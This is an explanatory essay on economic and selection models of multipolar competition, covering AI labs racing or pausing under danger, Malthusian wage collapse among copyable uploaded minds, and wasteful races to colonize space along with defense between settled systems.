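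These low thresholds depend on the extreme danger in the example. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, a year of racing still carries a 45% chance of disaster, but under the same formulas, disaster is certain whenever trust is below 38%. The firms need more trust because a less dangerous race gives them less reason to stop. A moderately dangerous technology could therefore be harder to stop than a very dangerous one.

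Better monitoring can also backfire. Fast news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by racing until the other has visibly stopped, and if both firms do this, a pause on an agreed date fails. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which trust is about 8% and the hazard is 1. If the average delay in the news is more than 2.3 years, the firms can still stop together. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, no firm ever stops. If it is less than seven months, a firm does better by stopping first. States that agree on inspections could have the same problem if the inspections are good enough to encourage waiting but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

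### Slowing down and speeding up again

A permanent stop is drastic, and states would find it hard to make one they could not reverse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms resume after stopping. In its model, a safety threshold rises at a constant rate as researchers learn to handle more capable systems. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays the same or grows as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the firm.

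They compare racing with a strategy they call pacing. Two tied firms that pace will race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold does. If they are somewhat above it, both pause. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may slow down and give up its lead so that the two can advance safely together. But if the leader is too far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting and races on, so an agreement to pace the technology may come too late.

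Which strategy can last depends on four quantities:

- g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development.
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and it is smaller than α.
- The effective hazard is a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these values, both are equilibria.

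The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. When both slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so its net loss is proportional to α − β. If only one firm slows down, its rival keeps advancing, so the slower firm's loss is proportional to α. In the middle region, the danger is great enough to justify the smaller loss but not the larger one, which makes this an assurance game played over time.

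In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. In units of current profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each of two tied firms at the safety threshold, and permanent racing is worth 0.34. If a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races, it gets 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Each firm would therefore prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects the other to race.

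Fast safety progress and patience both make pacing easier to sustain. If safety advances at 90% of the maximum speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger rivalry, meaning a higher β, can also help. It lowers the first cutoff because firms gain less from racing each other when each firm's progress does more harm to the other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, rivals take greater risks when they mind each other's success more.

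AI companies also have unreleased internal systems, so a rival can't always see how far they have got. A firm that can hide its progress for a fixed time can build a lead before its rival responds. If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails however short this delay is. If the hazard is above the second cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough.

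Firms can tolerate a longer delay in observing each other when the danger is greater. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other values are the same as in the example, a hazard of 0.7 allows a delay of 0.20 time units, and a hazard of 0.9 allows 0.61, about three times as long. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms might benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal research, which would shorten the delay.

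### How large the parts of the incentive are

Gan's formula for how much danger another month of delay must remove also shows the size of each part of the incentive to race. With three labs racing, another month must cut the total hazard over the whole race by at least 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience, 0.5 from each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

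By this measure, the contest accounts for 94% of the difference between racing and a common rule, under which only impatience remains. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed pace, so the percentage mostly shows that impatience and shared danger are too weak to produce a race that fast in his model.

The split also changes with the level of danger. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the minimum falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe in the more dangerous case and 44% in the less dangerous one.

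With the prize and other values fixed, the minimum is 0.25% for one lab, 5.0% for two, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The largest increase is from one lab to two, which fits the view that having any rival matters more than having many. But a lab can contest a prize only if it has rivals, so the contest and the number of labs are not separate causes whose effects can be added together.

Gan's results also suggest that one lab slowing down first would achieve much less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But the labs in his model can't make their restraint depend on what a rival later does, and that kind of conditional restraint is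 the main source of cooperation in both models by Fudenberg and Koh.

### Number, information and beliefs compared

The contest for shares can be used to compare the effect of the number of firms with the effect of how well they understand the danger. Fudenberg and Koh plot a version in which the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as technology advances, k is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The percentages below come from extending their formulas to one, three and five firms. They show the chance of disaster if the firms go as far as the upper limit allows, first when they know the true hazard and then when they all believe it is half its true level.

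| Number of firms | Firms know the hazard | Firms think it is half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 63% |
| 2 | 78% | 97% |
| 3 | 85% | 99% |
| 5 | 89% | 99% |

Even at the lower limit, two firms that know the hazard run a 44% risk, twice that of a single firm. Most of the effect of polarity comes from adding this first rival. But a single firm that underestimates the hazard by half runs a 63% risk, which is within the range for two well-informed firms. The reward for being ahead also affects the risk. If k were 0.25, five well-informed firms would run a risk of at most 53%, compared with up to 78% for two firms when k is 1.

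Monitoring and trust affect the danger only when there are rivals, but in a two-firm race they can determine whether the firms stop immediately or disaster is certain. These models therefore support the claim that a single power avoids a problem that several powers have to solve, but they give little support to the stronger claim that several powers must race to disaster.

Extra rivals probably make that problem harder, although none of the results on trust covers more than two firms. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of a firm's rivals are willing falls from 90% with one rival to 66% with four.

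The comparison depends on assumptions that favor restraint. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree about it. Real powers might not, and one that sees little danger would keep going after a more worried rival had stopped. The firms in the models, except those that never stop, also reason correctly about what the other will do. Leaders who are overconfident, or whose domestic critics punish them for falling behind, might not stop even if stopping were in their country's interest.

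Whether firms stop also depends on the kind of danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the hazard continues after everyone has stopped, with no safety research to reduce it. A firm would then stop only if continuing raised the hazard fast enough, however high it already was. A uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect. They also conjecture that if every firm near the frontier adds to the danger, one firm's decision to stop could make the race safer for the others and so encourage them to race for longer.

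## Population models in which competition drives income to subsistence

The race models follow a few rivals over months or years. Over much longer periods, competition could make nearly everyone poor even if no race ends in disaster. The English economist Thomas Malthus published the underlying argument in 1798. If a population can grow faster than its output, income per head falls until the population stops growing. This happens at subsistence income, which is just enough to keep a worker alive.

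Take a country with a fixed amount of farmland, where four times as many workers produce only twice as much food. Its population grows whenever income per head is above 1.

| | Population | Output | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| After the population grows | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| After an invention doubles output | 400 | 800 | 2 |
| After the population grows again | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 |

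The invention makes people richer for a while, but in the end the country has four times as many people, and they are as poor as before. Most of history looked roughly like this. J. Bradford DeLong's *Rethinking Productivity Growth* (2017) puts the average income of almost all human populations between 7000 BC and AD 1500 at less than $1.50 a day in today's terms. The average person is now about 20 times richer.

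*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a history blog, calls Malthus's logic "ironclad" but says all of his premises are at least a little wrong. For example, Malthus took his rate of population growth from an unusual period. People in richer countries now have fewer children, and the post predicts that living standards will keep rising as the world's population approaches a peak of about 10.5 billion.

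Robin Hanson thinks this escape is temporary. In his essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he points to groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, who have much larger families than their neighbors. He argues that such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy and bring income back down, unless strong central controls prevent it. He calls the present era the "dream time", when people are rich enough to live long and happily while acting on false beliefs and on values that do not help them survive or multiply.

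This argument depends on how many children keep their parents' values. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a population that otherwise only replaces itself, and the group grows at 3% a year. If every child stays, the group is half of the population after about 230 years. If half of each 25-year generation leaves and adopts the majority's family size, the group never exceeds about 4% of the population, but the total population still grows without limit, at a rate that approaches 0.2% a year. If more than about 52% leave, the group shrinks and growth stops. Hanson answers in an earlier essay that openness to outsiders' values can itself be inherited, so selection should favor groups whose children resist those values.

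### Workers who can copy themselves

People take decades to raise and train a child, which gives the economy time to grow. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers workers without this delay. An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers would build it by scanning the brain's small parts and simulating how they interact, without having to understand how the whole brain works. A good enough upload would behave like the original person, and a copy could start work immediately. The population of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, if somebody paid for it.

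Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let herself be copied. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. She needs no savings, because an investor can lend the copy the price of its hardware and collect repayments from its wages.

In an invented example, running a copy costs 2 a year, lawyers earn 100, and three uploaded lawyers would accept minimum incomes of 50, 20 and 5. All three make copies until the wage falls to 50, when the first stops. The second stops at 20, and the third continues until the wage is 5. By then her copies do most of the legal work. Wages end up near the lowest amount that any capable upload will accept, even if the others wanted to keep them high. Hanson adds that this requires enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to limit their numbers.

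In this example the wage stops falling at 5 because of the last lawyer's preferences, although a copy could survive on 2. Hanson doubts such preferences would persist. Investors would look for capable people willing to work for less, and each round of copying would multiply those people's values along with their skills. But he does not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Selection would favor whoever earned the highest long-term return for their line of copies, so it would also work against reckless copying. Leisure would survive where it made workers more productive.

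In the chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extends the argument to all cheap substitutes for human labor. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he expects human wages to fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be too little for a human to live on. He assumes that the substitutes arrive quickly, that governments regulate them lightly, and that property rights are secure.

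The guide quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who disagrees. He thinks smart machines will always complement human labor, so people who work well with them will become extremely rich and pay others well for personal services. The guide questions how a human could earn more than a machine costs to run once the machine can do everything the human can. Comparative advantage means people would still have something to sell, but it might not earn them a living wage. Cowen's view therefore seems to require some work that customers will accept only from humans.

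### Growth against the speed of light

Expansion into space would not remove the limit on resources for a population that keeps growing exponentially. Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the volume they reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth year of expansion, that volume increases by a factor of 1,000 at most, while a population growing by 1% a year increases by a factor of about 10³⁹.

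After t years, a volume proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t per year. If the population grows by 1% a year, the space per person increases for the first 300 years and shrinks afterwards. If it grows by 0.1% a year, the space per person begins to shrink after 3,000 years. Slower population growth delays the decline proportionally, but any constant growth rate above zero eventually exceeds that of the volume.

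Hanson uses the number of atoms in our galaxy, about 10⁷⁰, to show how soon growth would have to end. A population of eight billion growing by 1% a year would reach one person per atom in under 14,000 years, long before anyone could cross the galaxy. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would increase by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, which he thinks is impossible with so few atoms.

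These calculations show that population growth must average almost zero in the long run, but not that people must be poor when growth stops. A population could level off while each member owned a planet. Incomes fall to subsistence only if some people keep multiplying until poverty stops them, and nobody else can prevent this or keep away from them.

### Low wages and rich owners

Low wages do not mean low incomes for everyone. Cheaper workers would increase total output, and most of the gain would go to whoever owned the hardware, land and companies. Someone who now earns 50,000 from work and 10,000 from investments would be better off if wages fell to 1,000 and investment income rose to 100,000, but someone with the same job and no investments would have only the 1,000 to live on.

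Hanson therefore advises people to diversify their assets before uploads arrive, and he prefers taxing uploads to banning them. He notes that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. People who chose not to copy themselves could still live very well, though their descendants would own a declining share of the world's wealth.

Whether people who don't copy themselves stay rich depends partly on how new minds get their first resources. Suppose 100 people each own 100 units, a mind needs 1 unit to live, and only one of the 100 wants to make copies. If parents must provide for their copies from their own resources, this person can create a lineage of 100 minds at subsistence, and the other 99 people keep 100 units each. If every new mind is entitled to an equal share of a common pool, the copying can continue until there are 10,000 minds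 with 1 unit each. *Superintelligence 17* explains that Bostrom's prediction of a population limited only by resources applies most directly to a common pool, and that requiring parents to provide for their copies is a way to avoid it.

The argument may therefore show that most minds are poor, since the poor are the ones who multiply, but it does not show that all are. The numbers of the poor could also undo the property rights that protect everyone else. Copies with equal votes could soon outvote the owners and redistribute their property, and Hanson accepts that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. Property rights in one country also would not restrain another country's army.

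### When limits on copying cost power

The contract lawyers compete in a single labor market, which could be in one country or under a world government. Wages would fall as low under a single power that allowed free copying as under several that did. To prevent this, the single power would have to want to limit copying and be able to enforce the limit. Hanson warned in 1994 that people might make copies in secret even under a world government, and he has since argued that a limit with gaps would favor those best at evading it.

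Several powers could each impose the same limit at home. A commenter on *This is the Dream Time* expected this, because rulers tend to restrict reproduction where it causes trouble for them. Poor, crowded regions could then exist alongside regions that stayed rich. Hanson predicted in an earlier essay that a ban in one country would only delay uploads, since another country would develop them. Another country probably would, but having a neighbor full of poor copies would not by itself make the country with the ban poor.

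The number of powers matters here only if limiting copying weakens a power's ability to protect itself. Suppose two powers start with equal economies. One allows copying and doubles its output every year, while the other forbids copying and doubles its output every 20 years. After ten years, the first economy is more than 700 times as large as the second. The ban will not last if the first power can use this advantage to seize the other's resources, but it could last indefinitely if the second can defend itself with far fewer resources. With two powers, the same population model can therefore give opposite results, depending on military technology.

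Limiting its population might even make a power stronger. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post that responds to Hanson, supposes that the strongest military of the far future needs a lot of capital for each person. Once powers have claimed all available resources, each would limit reproduction to avoid becoming weaker. For example, if a power divides 100 units of resources between people, who each use 1 unit, and machines, its strength might be the square root of people times machines. Its strength would then be 30 with 90 people and 10 units of machines, but would reach its maximum of 50 with 50 of each. Competition would therefore keep its population at half of what its resources could support.

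The 50 people would be rich only if the machines produced goods for them, and a power under constant threat would use the machines for weapons instead. The post suggests that the same capital could supply consumers in peacetime. Incomes could then be high even with several powers, provided that the powers competed hard enough to limit their populations but not so hard that they spent everything on defense.

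The post also mentions that specialized AI systems that nobody regards as sentient could do most of the work. A power could then limit the number of people without limiting its workforce, and the ban in the earlier example would put it at almost no disadvantage. This may be the most important gap in Hanson's argument, which depends on productive workers also being people who need an income. If the number of workers grows but the number of people does not, Malthus's argument no longer has much bearing on how people live.

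### Minds without consciousness

An unconscious workforce could serve rich owners, but it could also replace them. Bostrom describes their replacement as the worst case in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He supposes that people learn to transfer their thinking, piece by piece, to external programs that are not conscious. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) calls this a scenario of "mindless outsourcers". A person might begin by paying for a program to do arithmetic, then use others to handle language and make personal decisions. Anybody who kept doing these things in their own mind would be slower or more expensive. Eventually the economy might be full of complex, intelligent activity that nobody experiences.

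Bostrom argues that even if minds stayed conscious, competition could remove most of what makes their lives worth having. People enjoy art, humor and friendship partly because these once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, nonstop work might be more successful than these activities. He suggests that much of culture serves to display a person's qualities, and that a more efficient method, such as auditing, could replace it. In the reading group's discussion, one participant asked why men do not already attract women by showing them audited accounts. The guide's author replied that being the first to change a custom is hard because looking odd sends a bad signal, and that people often signal the same quality in several ways.

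Small disadvantages could be enough over very long periods. If conscious minds started with as many resources as their unconscious rivals and fell behind by 0.1% a year, they would have 37% as much after 1,000 years and about 1/22,000 as much after 10,000 years.

Nobody has established that consciousness is a competitive disadvantage. It may come automatically with some ability that a competitive mind needs, in which case competition would preserve it. Sotala lists an inability to become mindless outsourcers among the facts that could block the scenario. The argument also requires that unconscious systems take resources from conscious minds, or that conscious minds choose to give up their consciousness to keep pace. Conscious owners with secure property could let unconscious machines do all the work and still keep what they had.

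Bostrom's singleton could respond by taxing activities that nobody values and supporting conscious minds that live well. This would work only if it could tell which minds were conscious. If it judged wrongly, it might finish replacing conscious minds with unconscious ones, even without competition.

### Whether subsistence lives are bad

Hanson accepts much of the prediction but not the gloomy conclusion. In his 1994 essay, he argues that uploads who make many poor copies must prefer them to one rich copy, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. *This is the Dream Time* predicts that people near subsistence will be "basically happy". A digital mind's basic needs are hardware and energy, so it could be poor without being hungry, cold or ill. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next guide, quotes Bostrom on a related point, that the lives of biological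 humans in a future Malthusian world need not resemble those of the past.

Selection weakens the argument from choice. It favors uploads who will accept a hard life, whether or not that life is good for them, so their willingness to make copies is poor evidence about how the copies feel. The original also decides before the copy has lived the life in question, and some copies would have no choice. Hanson himself worries that pirates could steal an upload and torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

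We also don't know which feelings competition would reward. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers against imagining how they would feel about constant work without their loved ones, because the workers might be very different from them. He thinks how people feel on average when they work today is somewhat more relevant. Assadi observes that digital workers could evolve to enjoy their work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either could make them productive, so we can't judge from productivity alone whether their lives would be good.

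Hanson is less confident about the moral question than about the economics. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, he writes that he cannot confidently call people wrong if they study these descendants in detail and still want to disown them. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after the 2009 essay, he admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to strong selection could be. Even if life were pleasant for minds adapted to subsistence, many generations might suffer before that adaptation.

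If subsistence lives are good, a world with many of them could be better than a world with a few rich lives. Suppose the same resources can support either 100 minds at subsistence or ten rich ones, and each rich life has a value of 8. If each subsistence life has a value of 1, the crowded world totals 100 and the rich world 80. If each subsistence life is slightly worse than no life, with a value of −1, the crowded world totals −100. Someone who cares about the average rather than the total would prefer the rich world in both cases. Adding up the value of lives implies that a big enough population of barely worthwhile lives would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and many reject adding up lives because of it.

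The case for a single power that limits copying depends on whether subsistence lives are good or bad. The limit could prevent an enormous amount of suffering if they are bad, but if they are good and total welfare matters, it could make the future worse by preventing most of the worthwhile lives that would otherwise exist.

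## Selection models of competition for resources in space

Even a small population could waste the resources of space if rival groups spent them on reaching the next star first. Robin Hanson described this possibility in the colonization model that Bostrom's warning about the cosmic commons draws on.

### A race from star to star

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines a wave of colonists spreading outward from one origin. They travel in seeds, vessels that carry whatever a new colony needs to start. A seed lands at an oasis, such as a star, and the colony there grows until it can launch seeds of its own.

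Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. In his model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands there. Colonists differ in how they try to spread, and their descendants tend to inherit their approach.

Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. The number that a colony can expect to deliver safely is

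G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

R(s) is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds after growing for s years, and C is the amount each seed requires. A(x) is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive a flight of x light-years. If seeds fly at speed v, a generation lasts T = s + x/v years, and the colonists advance at an average speed of x/T.

At the leading edge of the wave, every oasis ahead is unoccupied. Hanson argues that the colonists there will be those with the highest x/T for which G is at least 1. A line of colonists dies out if G is below 1, but when G is above 1, some of its members can leave a little earlier or fly a little farther without dying out, and they will pull ahead of the rest. In the long run, G is therefore exactly 1 at the edge, so only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

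In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every 10 light-years. A colony can launch 16 seeds after 100 years, 256 after 150 years and 1,024 after 300 years, by which time its growth has slowed.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 40 light-years | 180 | 22% of light speed |
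| 150 | 256 | 80 light-years | 310 | 26% of light speed |
| 300 | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 500 | 20% of light speed |

In this model, the colonists who stay at the edge of the expansion wait 150 years and then send 256 seeds so far that only one founds a new colony. If they sent the seeds only 40 light-years, they would found 16 colonies, but they would advance at just 17% of light speed and fall behind the edge.

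The same pressure leads colonists to put far more resources into tougher seeds. If a new design halved the failure rate, 16 seeds would be enough to cover 80 light-years, so the colonists would put up to 16 times as many resources into each one. For longer flights, Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as hardy can be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

### What remains behind the frontier

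Most colonists eventually fall behind the edge through bad luck. Hanson describes their choices with a second equation:

U(here) = the highest achievable value of G × Q × U(there)

U is how much colonists value a successful landing at a given place and time, and Q is the chance that a seed finds its target unoccupied. A landing is valuable in this equation only because it leads to later landings. Colonists who have fallen behind therefore keep trying to catch up. They stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones as the best ones fill up, but they do not stop to enjoy what they have.

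They also ignore anything that takes too long to exploit. When a colony's growth falls below a certain rate, it launches its seeds and nearly everyone leaves. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The resources left behind could include most of a star's light and mass, along with clouds of gas and dust.

The model predicts that colonists would leave large amounts of resources unused, although the paper's title suggests they would burn everything. Hanson does not estimate what fraction the race would destroy. More patient settlers might use the rest later, but he admits that he has not properly analyzed slower waves of colonists with different preferences.

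He hoped the model might explain why we see no aliens. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the sun had found that less than 1% of each star's light was blocked, which might mean that colonists had passed through and left. But the stars would look the same if no colonists had ever existed. A better test would be to look for a distant wall of colonizing activity, or for a local shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

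Hanson's 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes much more activity behind the frontier than his earlier account. It considers colonies that leave a few members behind after launching their seeds. Those members could develop the abandoned oasis and resettle neighboring ones. The race selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind.

The invented example shows how weak this selection can be. Suppose a colony sets aside the resources for one of its 256 seeds so that a few people can stay. Its descendants fly slightly less far in each generation. When the front has crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, they are about 34 light-years behind it, less than half the length of one flight. Meanwhile, almost every oasis along their route could have permanent residents with time for things other than racing.

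### Expanding first and using the resources later

Critics of the 1998 model have taken this idea further. Suppose two civilizations start expanding from neighboring stars at about the same time. One wants only to spread, while the other wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The second can copy the first's strategy until nothing is left to claim, and only then start using what it holds for its own purposes.

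It would need to send instructions about what to do later, but these would add very little to the data a seed already needs to navigate and build a colony. If the instructions slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, the seed would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling 10 billion light-years. Even if that guess is too low by a factor of a thousand, the seed would be only 10 light-years behind, and luck would matter far more than the extra load.

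In an infinite universe, even the smallest handicap would eventually decide the race. But our universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for any seed to reach them. In *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg (2018) puts the farthest reachable distance at about 15 billion light-years. The race therefore ends, and a civilization that knows this has no reason to burn the last resources it reaches.

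This strategy requires the descendants to keep the same instructions for a very long time. Animals could not do this, because their genes mutate and selection would favor any mutants that never stopped racing. Digital colonists could correct copying errors by comparing many copies of their instructions, but this would not stop colonists who understand their instructions from deciding to change them.

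The strategy also doesn't reduce waste during the race, because the patient civilization has to burn as many resources as its rival. If the minds that run the seeds and colonies can suffer, the expansion could cause great harm before any of the good lives begin.

If the strategy works and the race wastes little, each civilization ends up with about half of the reachable universe. If the second civilization sees no value in its rival's half, it considers this result about half as good as owning everything. A coin toss to decide which of them became the only power would have the same expected value. In this case, how resources are divided between different values matters, but having two powers instead of one does not by itself make the future worse on average.

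### Many short flights or a few long ones

In Hanson's model, colonists travel a short distance and stop to build more seeds, so selection has many generations to act on. The 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg considers a civilization whose seeds can. In earlier work that he draws on, the civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to launch seeds directly to every reachable galaxy. Each seed then founds a colony that sends more seeds to the stars of its own galaxy, so reaching a particular star takes only a few generations.

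Suppose that one colonist in 100,000 cares only about racing, and that the number of these racers relative to everyone else at the edge grows by 1% per generation. If each flight covers 80 light-years, crossing 100,000 light-years takes 1,250 generations, and the racers end up outnumbering everyone else there by more than two to one. If the crossing takes two flights, they remain about one in 100,000. In the model, racers can therefore start out very rare and still become the majority, but only if long flights are impractical.

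Sandberg shows that a group can still gain by stopping to collect resources nearby before setting out for a distant target. In his example, one group travels 200 light-years at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can reach only 55% and would need 361 years. But if it first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering, because a shorter stay provides too little energy and a longer one gives the rival too great a head start.

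Over the largest distances, a seed can also get farther by stopping and speeding up again, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting seed relative to the galaxies around it. A seed launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light-years if it never stops and 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years. Stopping that often still produces very few generations compared with Hanson's model.

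Starting resources may matter most in this kind of race. If two groups start from the same place with mature technology and each can see the other's plans, the richer one can send a slightly faster seed to every target and claim them all. The poorer group's best hope is to concentrate on a few targets in secret. Nearly all the settlers from a world with two unequal powers might therefore belong to the richer one.

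### The energy cost of racing near light speed

A seed travelling at speed v has a kinetic energy per kilogram of (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy can bring the seed to light speed.

The seed also has to brake at its destination, and accelerating the braking fuel takes extra energy at launch. The last column of the table applies Sandberg's formula for a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light. The figures include the payload, the braking fuel and the mass that the launch site converts into energy.

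| Speed | Kinetic energy of 1 kg | Mass with the same energy | Time to travel 100,000 light-years | Total mass used per kg delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.16 × 10¹⁷ joules | 1.3 kg | 111,111 years | 10 kg |
| 0.99c | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules | 6.1 kg | 101,010 years | 100 kg |
| 0.999c | 1.92 × 10¹⁸ joules | 21.4 kg | 100,100 years | 1,000 kg |

Raising the speed from 0.99c to 0.999c takes ten times the total resources but shortens the trip by less than 1%. Even a beam of light would arrive only 100 years before the fastest seed in the table.

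People draw opposite conclusions from figures like these. Some think rivals will use almost any amount of resources to travel slightly faster, because whoever arrives first gets the whole star. Others think rivals will soon reach a point where more speed is no longer useful, and that the total resources used to get there will still be small compared with what they gain.

The totals support the second view. Sandberg mentions payloads of up to 500 tons and counts ten billion stars in the galaxy. Delivering 500 metric tons to each star at 0.999c would use about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, less than a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass. Real rockets would be less efficient and some seeds would fail, but the margin is large enough to allow for both.

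Physical hazards also limit how fast rivals can go. At these speeds, the thin gas between the stars acts like a powerful beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that it would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a long thin cylinder could reach 99.995% before getting that hot. A collision with a large enough dust grain could destroy a small seed at much lower speeds. Heavier seeds can carry more shielding, so rivals could keep using more resources to go faster. But Sandberg finds that the resources needed for the highest feasible speed are tiny compared with those within reach.

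Once everybody flies at the maximum speed, however, they may compete by sending more seeds. Suppose an unclaimed galaxy is worth 100 units to each of two equal rivals, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of their total spending on seeds. In equilibrium, each spends 25 units. If either spent one more, its chance of winning would rise by just under one percentage point, which is worth slightly less than the unit spent. Together, they spend 50 units, half the galaxy's value.

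With n equal powers, the fraction burned is (n − 1)/n, which is zero for one power, half for two and 80% for five. Among the space models, this is the clearest case of waste that depends directly on the number of powers. As in several of the race models, most of the increase comes from adding the first rival.

A real race might not work like this. Colonists can burn only what they can turn into seeds before the race is over. If they must rely on starlight, 100,000 years of racing would use at most about a hundred-thousandth of the light that a star like the sun produces in its lifetime. If they can convert matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes, they could burn far more. Nobody knows how quickly an advanced civilization could use up a star, and that rate affects the amount of waste more than the exact energy needed to reach 0.999c.

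Sandberg concludes that the desire for speed is unlikely to waste a large share of the universe. He worries more about conflict and about people using resources too early. If the best use of energy is computation in the far future, when the universe is colder, he thinks using it too soon could reduce the amount of computation by a factor of 10³⁰.

### Attack and defense between settled systems

A civilization that plans to use its resources later has to keep them until then. Hanson's 1998 model assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis. His 2008 chapter supports this assumption by arguing that an invader has to send its forces across enormous distances, while even a moderately developed colony has all its resources at hand. Hanson thinks it might be feasible to destroy a colony from far away, but this would not win its resources. Sandberg adds that the defenders could destroy their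 own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who wanted the resources would lose by attacking.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes how this might work between neighboring galaxies, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Each civilization has mature technology and controls the energy of an entire galaxy. An attacker has three main weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning and could destroy a planet almost instantly. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes just as long to arrive. It can hit a planet or star on a predictable path, but not a habitat that moves at random.
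- **High-speed projectiles** can steer toward a moving target. At 90% of light speed, however, they could give the defender about a quarter of a million years of warning. The defender needs only to push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down, and their exhaust makes them easy to see for thousands of years.

An essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that an invasion fleet must also accelerate the fuel it needs for braking. At 0.9c, sending a one-kilogram projectile takes the equivalent of at least 2.3 kilograms of mass, while delivering a kilogram that can stop takes 10.

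These advantages depend on distance and preparation. A projectile launched at 0.9c from a star four light-years away would give only about five months of warning, and a new colony might have few defenses. Wiblin himself points out that humanity is extremely vulnerable while it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Defense could therefore be hard early in settlement and easy later. A power that can destroy colonies but not capture them might also extort resources by threatening to attack.

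Strong defense would make it safe for each civilization to stop racing and use what it has. The race for unclaimed systems would continue, and might even intensify, because whoever arrived first would keep them for billions of years. Wiblin expects a relatively short land grab, lasting perhaps a few million years, to settle who owns most of the universe. To prevent that race, the powers would need to agree on who could claim what before anyone arrived.

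### Dividing space before anyone leaves

Hanson thinks there is only a limited period in which anyone could impose such rules, beginning when competitive interstellar colonization becomes possible. At first, the region around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, so it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves without permission. When its growth slows, it can no longer catch those who leave. If enough colonists with different preferences have left by then, he expects competition to take over at the frontier.

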